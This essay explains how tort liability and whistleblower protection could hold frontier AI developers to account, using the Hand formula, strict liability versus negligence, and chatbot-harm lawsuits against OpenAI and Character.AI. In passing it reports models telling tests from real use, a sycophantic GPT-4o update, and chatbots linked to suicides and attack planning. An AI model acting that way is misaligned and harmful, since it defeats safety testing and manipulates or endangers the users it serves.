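# Liability and whistleblower protections as accountability tools for AI developers

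## What AI developers know that outsiders do not, and the two legal tools

Liability and whistleblower protection are two legal tools for holding companies to account. Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes. Whistleblower protection forbids a company from punishing a worker who reports a danger. Both are much older than AI, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union are now arguing over how to apply them to frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

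The case for liability and whistleblower protections starts from an information gap. A frontier developer learns what its models can do, and how they fail, before governments, customers or the people who might be hurt. It also mostly decides how much of that to share.

### What a developer learns first

Test results are the clearest example. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government about the weaknesses and say they did so "promptly." They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so the public cannot check how quickly they reported them.

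Near misses and security failures also show up inside the company first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before its models broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Outsiders also rarely see disagreement among staff. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on thirty complaints over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, and the company had closed it without telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own investigators wanted to alert the police but were overruled by the team in charge of public relations. OpenAI's chief strategy officer denies that public relations played any part. Outsiders have no good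 way to tell which account is right.

The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a public release generates information even if the developer doesn't cooperate, because users complain, researchers probe the model and journalists write about it. Internal use produces none of this. It also tends to involve fewer safeguards, since companies often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting on such models, and proposes that developers disclose their capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a worst case in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous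 model without any official knowing that it existed.

Developers don't fully understand their models either, so nobody knows some of what outsiders would like to know. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testing could miss dangerous capabilities. A legal tool might help fill these gaps if it gives developers a reason to investigate, but not if it only extracts what they already know.

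### Why the knowledge stays inside

Competition is the first reason. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that it pushes AI companies to put rapid capability gains ahead of thorough safety work, and a company that announces a serious flaw may have to stop and fix it while its rivals continue. Companies also have reputations to protect, because bad news about a model drives away customers and investors.

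Trade secrets are a third reason, and a partly legitimate one. A trade secret is confidential business information that gives a company an edge over its competitors. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a company's method for testing safety, which might qualify as a trade secret, from the test's result, such as a finding of substantial risk, which may well not. An employee could therefore often describe a danger without revealing how the model works.

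Finally, developers face legal exposure. An engineer's memo warning of a danger can help anyone who later sues over it, and an admission can lead authorities to investigate. Axios reported that in the week OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face breach, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

Some secrecy protects the public. If Anthropic and OpenAI published their attacks on cryptography, criminals could use them. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is keeping something secret to protect the public or to serve its own interests.

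### Liability: a price on harm

Most liability for injuries comes from tort law, under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury, even if the two have no contract. For example, a cyclist can sue the driver who knocked her down.

Usually she has to prove negligence, meaning that the other side failed to take reasonable care. A shop that leaves spilled oil on its floor all morning is negligent if a customer slips on it. Courts decide what care is reasonable, and they can find a practice careless even if the whole industry follows it. The standard illustration, which Kierans and colleagues retell, is a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one.

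Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI standards, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework, already have some legal force because a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful developer would do. This seems plausible, though they are extrapolating from other industries.

Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. In California, for example, a dog owner must pay for the injury if the dog bites a visitor, however carefully the owner kept it. Product liability law covers makers and sellers of products with defects in manufacture, design or warnings. If bad wiring in a new toaster starts a kitchen fire, the family can sue the manufacturer.

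Liability can bring out information both before and after an accident. Beforehand, the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to look for dangers and deal with them. Afterward, a US lawsuit may reach discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. For example, a patient who sues a hospital can demand the records of her operation and question the surgeon. If the Tumbler Ridge cases reach discovery, it could show what OpenAI's investigators recommended and who decided otherwise.

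### Whistleblower protection: one penalty fewer

An engineer who thinks a model is unsafe may keep quiet even if she knows whom to tell, because she could lose her job and her shares in the company. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticise the company. Whistleblower protection reduces that risk, but it doesn't require her to speak up, and in its basic form it doesn't pay her for doing so.

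A report that qualifies for this protection is called a protected disclosure. A nurse who tells the health inspector that her ward reuses needles has typically made one. Retaliation is any punishment for such a report, including punishments short of dismissal. For example, a hospital retaliates if it moves the nurse to permanent night shifts because she spoke to the inspector.

Legal protection for a report depends on what the worker reports and to whom. Wilson and colleagues distinguish reports to the employer, to a government body and to the public, usually through the press. They note that state laws typically also require the worker to have reasonable cause to believe the allegation, so a worker who makes an honest mistake can still be protected.

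They argue for whistleblower protections on the grounds that insiders find problems faster and more cheaply than outside monitors do. They think this is especially true of AI, because judging a system's risks often takes deep familiarity with it and government agencies have few people with the technical training.

### State and federal law, made by courts or legislatures

In the United States, Congress enacts federal law, which applies across the country, and each of the fifty states has its own legislature and courts. At both levels, legislatures enact statutes, and judges develop rules case by case, with each decision serving as a precedent for later ones. A legislature can replace a judge-made rule with a statute, as California's did for dog bites.

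Tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it. A developer that sells to the whole country therefore faces fifty broadly similar versions of negligence law that differ in their details. Even a federal court normally applies the tort law of a particular state. Congress can displace state rules with federal ones, which lawyers call pre-emption, and much of the debate over AI liability is about whether Congress should do so.

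Whistleblower protection comes mainly from separate statutes for particular fields. Congress has passed laws for workers in aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining, according to Wilson and colleagues. When they wrote in June 2025, AI workers had no such federal law, and state law covered them unevenly. California has since enacted SB 53, which covers frontier developers and protects some of their staff.

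### How the two tools differ from direct regulation

A government can also regulate the activity itself by requiring a company to get a licence before it acts, sending in auditors, or making the company report certain facts to an agency. Kwon and Casper give two American examples. Nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must file detailed trial protocols and results with the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. In both industries the regulator can see a danger before anyone gets hurt, even if no employee reports it.

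AI has rules of this kind, but Kwon and Casper found them weak on internal use. The California and New York acts they reviewed in January 2026 require confidential summaries of risk, but not the underlying test data or an independent check. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which oversight depends on information that only oversight could compel. A federal bill in their review would let officials request a developer's code and data, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

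Lawsuits and warnings from staff don't require an official to guess in advance where to look, because a plaintiff starts from an injury and an employee starts from what she has seen at work. But liability usually applies only after someone has been hurt, and whistleblowing depends on one person deciding to take a risk. Both work better alongside some direct regulation, since a warning is more useful when an agency can act on it.

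### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked three academic and policy leaders what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published the following June, tries to fit these pieces together in a set of principles, and takes no side on any particular bill. Under its motto, "trust but verify", developers should publish more of what they know, because they know the most about their models, and other people should be able to check it.

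Much of the argument rests on history. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed uncertainty. Lawsuits eventually forced the evidence out and ended in a 1998 settlement, under which the companies paid an estimated $200 billion or more over the first 25 years. Liability did bring the information to light in this case, but decades late. Similarly, ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

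Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume AI companies share those motives, and they note that many of the companies have published safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

Published frameworks have not made the industry open, however. Bommasani and colleagues relied on the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers each year on how much they disclose. The average score was 47 per cent for disclosure about risks, 31 per cent for what developers do to reduce them, and 15 per cent for the effects of models once in use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) then reported that the overall average had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100. The drop probably overstates how much any one developer changed, because the new edition added indicators and scored several companies for the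 first time, but it gives no sign of a voluntary trend towards openness.

Debates about "unregulated" AI often overlook the courts. Bommasani and colleagues point out that where no specific statute exists, judges apply tort, contract and criminal law to the new technology as best they can. Their example is the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's program that spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of all internet-connected machines within a day. The courts convicted the student, but this did not fix the weaknesses in the network.

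To get information out sooner, they recommend legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They also recommend whistleblower protection, and they present its design as a series of choices. A law might cover only employees or also contractors, which would bring in more potential witnesses but cost companies more to administer. It must also define which subjects a protected report can cover. Most existing laws focus on reports of illegal conduct, but a developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. They therefore suggest that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of reports, perhaps by borrowing "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity. The law should also state clearly where workers can take their reports, partly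 to keep trade secrets from leaking.

They respond to the objection that openness harms security and competition by arguing that industry norms are still so immature that companies could disclose a good deal more with little or no harm. This is their judgement, and they give no measurements to support it. Publishing the cryptography findings would do real harm, so the better option there is confidential disclosure to the government, which they also suggest and which Anthropic and OpenAI chose.

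They deliberately did not address how to enforce whistleblower protection or how it interacts with non-disclosure agreements, in which workers promise to keep company information confidential. For an employee who has already signed one, these may be the first questions to ask a lawyer.

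## How the threat of damages changes what a developer tests and discloses

In theory, the threat of damages should make a company spend on preventing harm until further prevention would cost more than it saves. For an AI developer, prevention includes testing. But the same threat can make a developer reluctant to test, because whatever it finds may later help someone sue.

### The Hand formula

The best-known rule for how much prevention is enough comes from a 1947 case about a barge on the Hudson River. A tug's crew rearranged the lines holding a group of barges, and one loaded with flour broke loose, hit another ship's propeller, sprang a leak and sank. No attendant was aboard to notice the leak, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept one there.

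Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the version economists use, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than P × L, where L is the size of the loss and P is how much the precaution lowers the probability of that loss.

Suppose a developer can spend $4 million on extra tests of a new model and on fixing the problems they reveal. This would cut the chance of the model causing $1 billion of harm from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, reducing expected harm from $10 million to $4 million. The $6 million reduction exceeds the $4 million cost, so the tests are worth doing, and a developer that skips them is negligent.

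Now suppose the developer has only $500 million. It is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. If it has to pay for any accident up to that limit, the tests lower its expected bill from $5 million to $2 million. It would be spending $4 million to save $3 million, so it skips them. The developer would need to have about $667 million to lose for the tests to save as much as they cost.

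*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives a general model of how liability affects the care a company takes. Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimises the total, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the company pays both parts of that total, so it also does best by minimising it. Under negligence, the court works out which x gives the smallest total, and the company pays damages only if it spent less than that. Meeting the standard is cheaper than falling short and risking damages, so the company meets it. Both rules therefore produce the same level of care, as long as the court has all the information it needs and the company can pay the damages.

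If the company can't pay in full, the two rules can give different results. The table shows the developer's expected costs in the example, in millions of dollars.

| Rule and means | If it tests | If it skips the tests | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, can pay $1 billion | 4 + 4 = 8 | 10 | Test |
| Strict liability, can pay $500 million | 4 + 2 = 6 | 5 | Skip |
| Negligence, can pay $1 billion | 4 | 10 | Test |
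| Negligence, can pay $500 million | 4 | 5 | Test |

Negligence does better in the last row because a developer that tests is not liable, so even reduced damages can be enough to make it test. But this advantage could disappear, because a plaintiff normally also has to prove that the missing tests would have prevented her injury. If courts could apply that requirement perfectly, the developer would pay only for the 0.6 percentage points of risk it added by not testing. Its expected damages would fall to $3 million, and it would skip the tests.

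Developers may also dispute what goes into the formula. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects them to argue that AI agents are so useful that even large risks look small in comparison, and it warns against assuming that a company can predict the benefits accurately but not the harms. A simpler answer is that the formula weighs the burden of a particular precaution, so the benefits of AI matter only if the precaution would sacrifice some of them. A $4 million round of tests might delay those benefits for a few weeks, but society would still get them.

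### What negligence misses

A court can only demand care that it can observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Nobody can establish this after a crash, so a driver who checks more often gains nothing in court. The equivalent for a developer might be how hard its testers tried to get a dangerous answer out of a model before recording that it refused. The log would show that they ran the test, but it would be much weaker evidence of how hard they tried. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however carefully it tested, so it has a reason to test well even if no judge could tell the difference.

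Negligence liability also has little effect on how much of a risky activity people do. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil imagines running someone over in his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining the precautions around a release but probably not whether it was reasonable to train and release a poorly understood system at all.

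In the example, the model still carries $4 million of expected harm after the extra tests. Suppose releasing it is worth $6 million to the developer. Under negligence, the developer pays only the $4 million for tests, so it releases the model and gains $2 million. But the full cost, including the remaining harm to other people, is $8 million, so society is $2 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would bear the full cost and would hold the model back.

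As Shavell points out, this problem grows with the harm that remains after a company has taken all reasonable care. For frontier AI, that harm could be large, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

Under strict liability, a court has to determine only what the harm was and who caused it, while negligence also requires it to determine how much care the company should have taken and how much it took. It's less clear which rule is cheaper to run overall, because strict liability brings more lawsuits but each one tends to cost less. Strict liability also gives victims less reason to be careful, since they get full compensation. The usual remedy is to deny damages to careless victims, but then the court has to assess the victim's care.

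US law mostly reserves strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Product liability is strict in name, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes its drift towards negligence except for manufacturing defects. Plaintiffs who allege a defective design must show that a reasonable alternative existed, and those who allege a failure to warn must show that the warnings were inadequate. Truly strict liability for AI would therefore go further than most current product law.

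### Warnings and discovery

Liability also affects what a company tells other people. Sellers can be liable for failing to warn of a danger they knew or should have known about, so a clear warning is often a good defence. A developer that tells hospitals its model makes mistakes with drug doses has a stronger defence if a hospital relies on the model anyway.

Strict liability can create a similar motive. If customers can protect themselves, a company that pays for their accidents has reason to tell them how to avoid them, even if the information makes the product look bad. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reaches this conclusion about products such as a drug that is safer with meals. The conclusion applies less well when the people harmed are strangers. If criminals use a model to shut down a power grid, the people who lose power had no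 chance to act on the developer's warnings.

Discovery can force a company to disclose information it didn't volunteer. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a developer's logs, risk assessments and choice of safeguards as evidence of whether it took reasonable care. However, this information comes out late, if at all. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out that a judgment can come years or even decades after the claim, and that the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment.

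### The incentive to stay ignorant

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may avoid investigating or documenting their models' risks for fear of helping a future plaintiff prove negligence.

The chemical industry offers the most detailed precedent. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 per cent of the chemicals on the market, and holds the courts partly responsible. To win a lawsuit, a person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but any danger it finds becomes the plaintiff's best evidence. If it does no research, probably nobody else will, and the lawsuit fails.

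Some states protect a manufacturer whose research was "state of the art" when it sold the product. Wagner thinks this protection is too unreliable to change manufacturers' decisions about testing. Plaintiffs can usually choose where to sue, so they can avoid those states, and a manufacturer can't know in advance how much testing a jury will consider enough. If the jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the manufacturer loses its protection and the plaintiff can use the manufacturer's research against it.

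Shavell's economic analysis, *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), concluded that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information about risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary, in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), says he found that the result under negligence depends on details of the rule, including whether liability is based on the decision to investigate as well as on the care taken. Wagner objects that Shavell's argument for strict liability assumes that plaintiffs can get the information elsewhere and win anyway.

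A second example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that one model in five has a dangerous capability and the rest are harmless, and that a developer can run a cheap evaluation to find out which kind it has. If its model is dangerous, it can spend $4 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Under strict liability, a developer that doesn't run the evaluation expects to pay $2 million, a fifth of the $10 million in expected damages from a dangerous model. A developer that runs it, and adds safeguards if needed, expects to pay $1.6 million before the cost of the evaluation, a fifth of the $8 million that safeguards and the remaining expected damages come to. The evaluation is therefore worth up to $400,000 to the developer.

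But if victims can win only by using the developer's own results, strict liability makes it cheaper not to run the evaluation. A developer that runs it still expects to pay $1.6 million plus the cost of the evaluation, while one that doesn't pays nothing.

Wagner limits the argument to harms that appear long after exposure, because it's usually easier to prove what caused an immediate injury. Some AI harms could be easier to trace than others. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical computer worm that escapes from a developer's own tests and spreads to millions of machines. Investigators might well trace it back to the developer, whether or not the developer had studied the risk. But someone whose bank password a criminal steals with AI's help may never learn that AI was involved, so a developer that hadn't studied the risk would be much better protected than in the worm case.

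Under negligence law, courts usually excuse a company for harms it could not have foreseen. Shavell notes that this weakens the incentive to look for risks. Frontier developers would struggle to use this defense for misuse in general, since many have publicly acknowledged that risk. It might still work for harm from a specific capability that a developer never tested for.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to investigate risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle model a cautious company that doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous. It can buy cover at an average price if it stays uninformed, but if it investigates, it may learn that it is high-risk and must pay more. The company can therefore be better off not knowing, under either strict liability or negligence.

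Forcing companies to disclose what they know doesn't solve this, and may make it worse. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the company announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad result or never tested. If disclosure is compulsory, the company can't hide bad results, so testing is worth less to it and fewer companies test. Customers learn more from each test, but there are fewer tests, so society can end up better or worse off.

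Polinsky and Shavell get the same result under negligence, because companies take due care and customers bear the remaining losses. Under strict liability, it makes no difference whether disclosure is voluntary or compulsory. Customers who will receive full compensation don't mind the risk, so a company gains nothing by hiding it. This is an argument for strict liability, but it applies poorly to catastrophic AI risk, because the victims might not be customers and no developer could compensate them in full.

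### A duty to test, and penalties for destroying evidence

An obvious response is to require companies to test. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, it should also require them to disclose the results.

Some figures Wagner collects suggest that a duty to test can work. A 1984 study by the US National Research Council found enough data for at least a partial safety assessment of 94 per cent of pesticides and 92 per cent of drugs, but only about 10 per cent of unregulated chemicals. Pesticide and drug makers must show that their products are safe enough before selling them. All of these manufacturers could face lawsuits, so regulation probably explains the difference better than liability does.

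The Environmental Protection Agency's power to order tests of ordinary chemicals case by case achieved much less. Before requiring tests, the agency had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people might be exposed to it. By 1989 it had complete test data for six chemicals. Kwon and Casper complain of the same problem in AI oversight, that officials need information before they can demand it.

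Companies with a duty to test also tend to run only the tests that the rule describes. Polinsky and Shavell note that US bicycle makers must test their brakes only for a rider of 150 pounds. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for only 30 minutes, and they don't have to check whether the smoke is toxic. A list of required AI tests would probably go out of date much faster than a rule about mattresses.

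Courts could also impose a duty to test. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin 2010) proposes treating the failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, a wrong against the community, so that a court could order tests before anyone had proved an injury. The law professor Alexandra Lahav has suggested a "knowledge remedy", which would require defendants to answer open questions about safety. A post criticizing the idea, *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, argues that a single study rarely settles what causes a disease, and that drug companies already face extensive testing requirements. The first objection also applies to AI, since one evaluation can't establish that a model is safe. The second is weaker for AI, because the California and New York acts don't require developers to prove safety before release.

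Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, count those records as evidence of reasonable care, or apply strict liability to some risks. Requiring investigation and documentation looks the most promising, given experience with pesticides and drugs. Counting the records in the developer's favour would help only if it were more predictable than the "state of the art" defence. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove what caused their injuries, and the chemical cases Wagner describes fail at that step.

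A company in the United States has to keep relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it deletes files to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the files would have hurt the company's case, or can rule against the company. A company that has received a request to preserve documents, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, would find it hard to claim that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit.

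Penalties for destroying records apply only if the records existed. They don't apply to a developer that never ran a test, or whose staff discussed the results only in person. Harsher penalties might even make staff more careful about what they write down.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Liability sometimes encourages testing and sometimes discourages it, which raises the question of how much governments should rely on it. Van der Merwe and colleagues see it as a way to fill gaps. Tort law already applies to AI developers, courts can adapt it to new facts, and companies may find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency. But a company can't pay more than it has, many victims will struggle to prove what caused their injuries, and nobody can easily sue over damage to an election. Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law even alongside good regulation, but if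 they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost. He wants strict liability, with punitive damages after near misses and compulsory insurance to cover the largest risks. Developers understand their models better than regulators do, so he would rather make them pay for harm and let them work out how to prevent it.

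Weil's best argument concerns safety measures that don't exist yet. A regulator can require known precautions, but it can't easily order a company to invent better ones. Strict liability rewards a company for inventing them. Weil slightly overstates his case when he says negligence would only require well-established practices. In the tugboat case, the court demanded more than the industry's usual practice, and Shavell shows that companies may take extra care if they don't know exactly where a court will draw the line. But the tugboat's owner could have bought a radio, and it's hard to imagine a court calling a developer careless for not using a technique nobody has invented.

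Even strict liability would leave developers with too little reason to do safety research, because competitors can benefit from the results without paying for them. Weil accepts this and suggests subsidies and prizes.

Weil is less convincing on the practical advantages. Strict liability does spare courts from deciding what reasonable care means for a frontier model, but the punitive damages he proposes would require a jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. He answers that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information, whereas the jury has already seen the system fail. That's a fair point about a single case, but a regulator with the right powers can order new tests before a release, while a jury mostly has to work with existing evidence. If developers have avoided looking for dangers, there may be little of it.

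Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that the developers who most underestimate the risks will be the keenest to go ahead. In the first example, a developer that believes its risk is a tenth of the true figure expects the $4 million of tests to save it only $600,000, so it skips them even if it could pay every claim in full. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, because an insurer would assess the risk itself and charge for it. He concedes that this is partly regulation. If a developer can't deploy a model until it finds an affordable insurer or enough capital to insure itself, the requirement works much like a licence.

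The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) falls between them, favouring capped strict liability for the developer alone, limited to a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

The gap-filler view is weak in another way, because it depends on good regulation arriving. When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in May 2024, the United States had little or no regulation of frontier AI. California and New York have since acted, but they don't require an independent check of what developers report. Weil's plan also depends on politics. He answers the complaint that courts move slowly by pointing out that liability rules could be set in advance by statute, but the bill would have to pass the same legislatures that have been slow to regulate.

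Liability would not cover some risks under any of these proposals. Weil imagines Meta publishing a powerful model that helps Chinese developers catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush out something harmful. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable, so he concedes that openly releasing such models may need direct regulation.

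## Suing an AI developer under existing law

Liability can change a developer's behavior only if injured people have a realistic chance of winning. Under existing US law, a plaintiff usually has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless or sold a defective product, that this caused her injury, and how much she lost. Even then, the developer may argue that a federal statute or the Constitution shields it from liability.

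Most of the leading cases concern chatbots and suicide or violence, not the large-scale disasters that many safety researchers worry about. But these cases are still the best evidence of how courts will treat a general-purpose model.

### The leading cases

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court that October. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed, including strict product liability and negligence.

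No jury heard those claims, because the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases. Conway's ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* has been influential, but it doesn't bind other courts.

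Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Watwe (2025) reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Seven more lawsuits followed in November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide.

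In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate twelve cases, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, so that one judge could manage their common questions. By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). On 1 December, families suing OpenAI were still learning whether the law can hold it responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

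The third group of cases concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people. A victim's widow has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A survivor filed a similar federal lawsuit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought a separate case for the state on 1 June 2026, after expanding an investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges (WFSU News, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*, 2026). His claims include negligence and product liability (Hooker, *State sues big tech giant claiming it hawked harmful product*, 2026). In September he asked the judge for a temporary injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI from developing new models until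 it had more safety measures. Kveglis called the request an escalation (*Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). The order would go far beyond compensation for the shooting and give one state judge control over a company's research.

### Duty: whom the developer must protect

Anyone whose actions create a risk of physical injury generally has a duty to take reasonable care. A developer that offers a chatbot to the public will struggle to argue that it owes its users no such duty. Duty is harder to establish when a user hurts somebody else, because US law doesn't generally require one person to control another or to warn a potential victim.

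Courts make exceptions for some special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits raise the similar question of whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police after its own systems flagged a user. Seven of the families also allege that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). They could win on that claim even if OpenAI had no such duty, because a company can be liable for a dangerous product.

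OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida precedent gives OpenAI some support, since a state appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* in a 1991 case about a psychiatrist's outpatient.

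If the duty to warn depended on what a company actually knew, developers would have a reason to stop monitoring conversations, much as negligence law can discourage testing. But a duty to find every threat could lead to many false reports. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in a million wrote something alarming in a given week, the company would have more than 700 cases to judge, including some from novelists writing fiction.

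### Defect: what counts as a product, and what a safer one would look like

A strict product liability claim requires a product. In court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If courts agree that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the strict liability claims will probably fail, although the families could still sue for negligence.

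An older case shows why it is difficult to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that product liability didn't cover the ideas in the book. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains something, but it is more like a chart when it guides a user through a task.

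Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. For example, a failure to check users' ages is a design problem whatever the chatbot talks about. Lawyers still disagree about how much she decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as having remained open. That overstates how much her ruling left open, but she ruled before trial, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

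Social media cases have split in a similar way. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook, reasoning that its platform was more like a service than a product. Later that year, a federal judge examined several platforms feature by feature and let some product claims continue.

The plaintiff must then show that the product is defective. Many states require proof that a reasonable alternative design existed. This is hard to prove for a language model because there is no agreed safe version to compare it with and no line of code that produced the harmful sentence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model produces certain words rather than others.

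Plaintiffs can avoid part of this problem by challenging features that the company chose. In a memorandum filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers list ChatGPT's persistent memory of intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, constant availability and tendency to prolong conversations. A court does not need to know what every part of the neural network does to decide whether ChatGPT should have ended a conversation about suicide.

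The lawyers also criticise sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy comes from training, so no engineer programmed each flattering reply. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was too sycophantic. The withdrawal is good evidence that the company could recognise and reduce the problem, even if it couldn't fully explain it.

California and Florida, the two states with the leading cases, are also relatively favourable to plaintiffs. In California, a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. She can also win by proving that the design caused her injury, unless the manufacturer shows that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In 2015, Florida's Supreme Court refused to require plaintiffs to present an alternative design.

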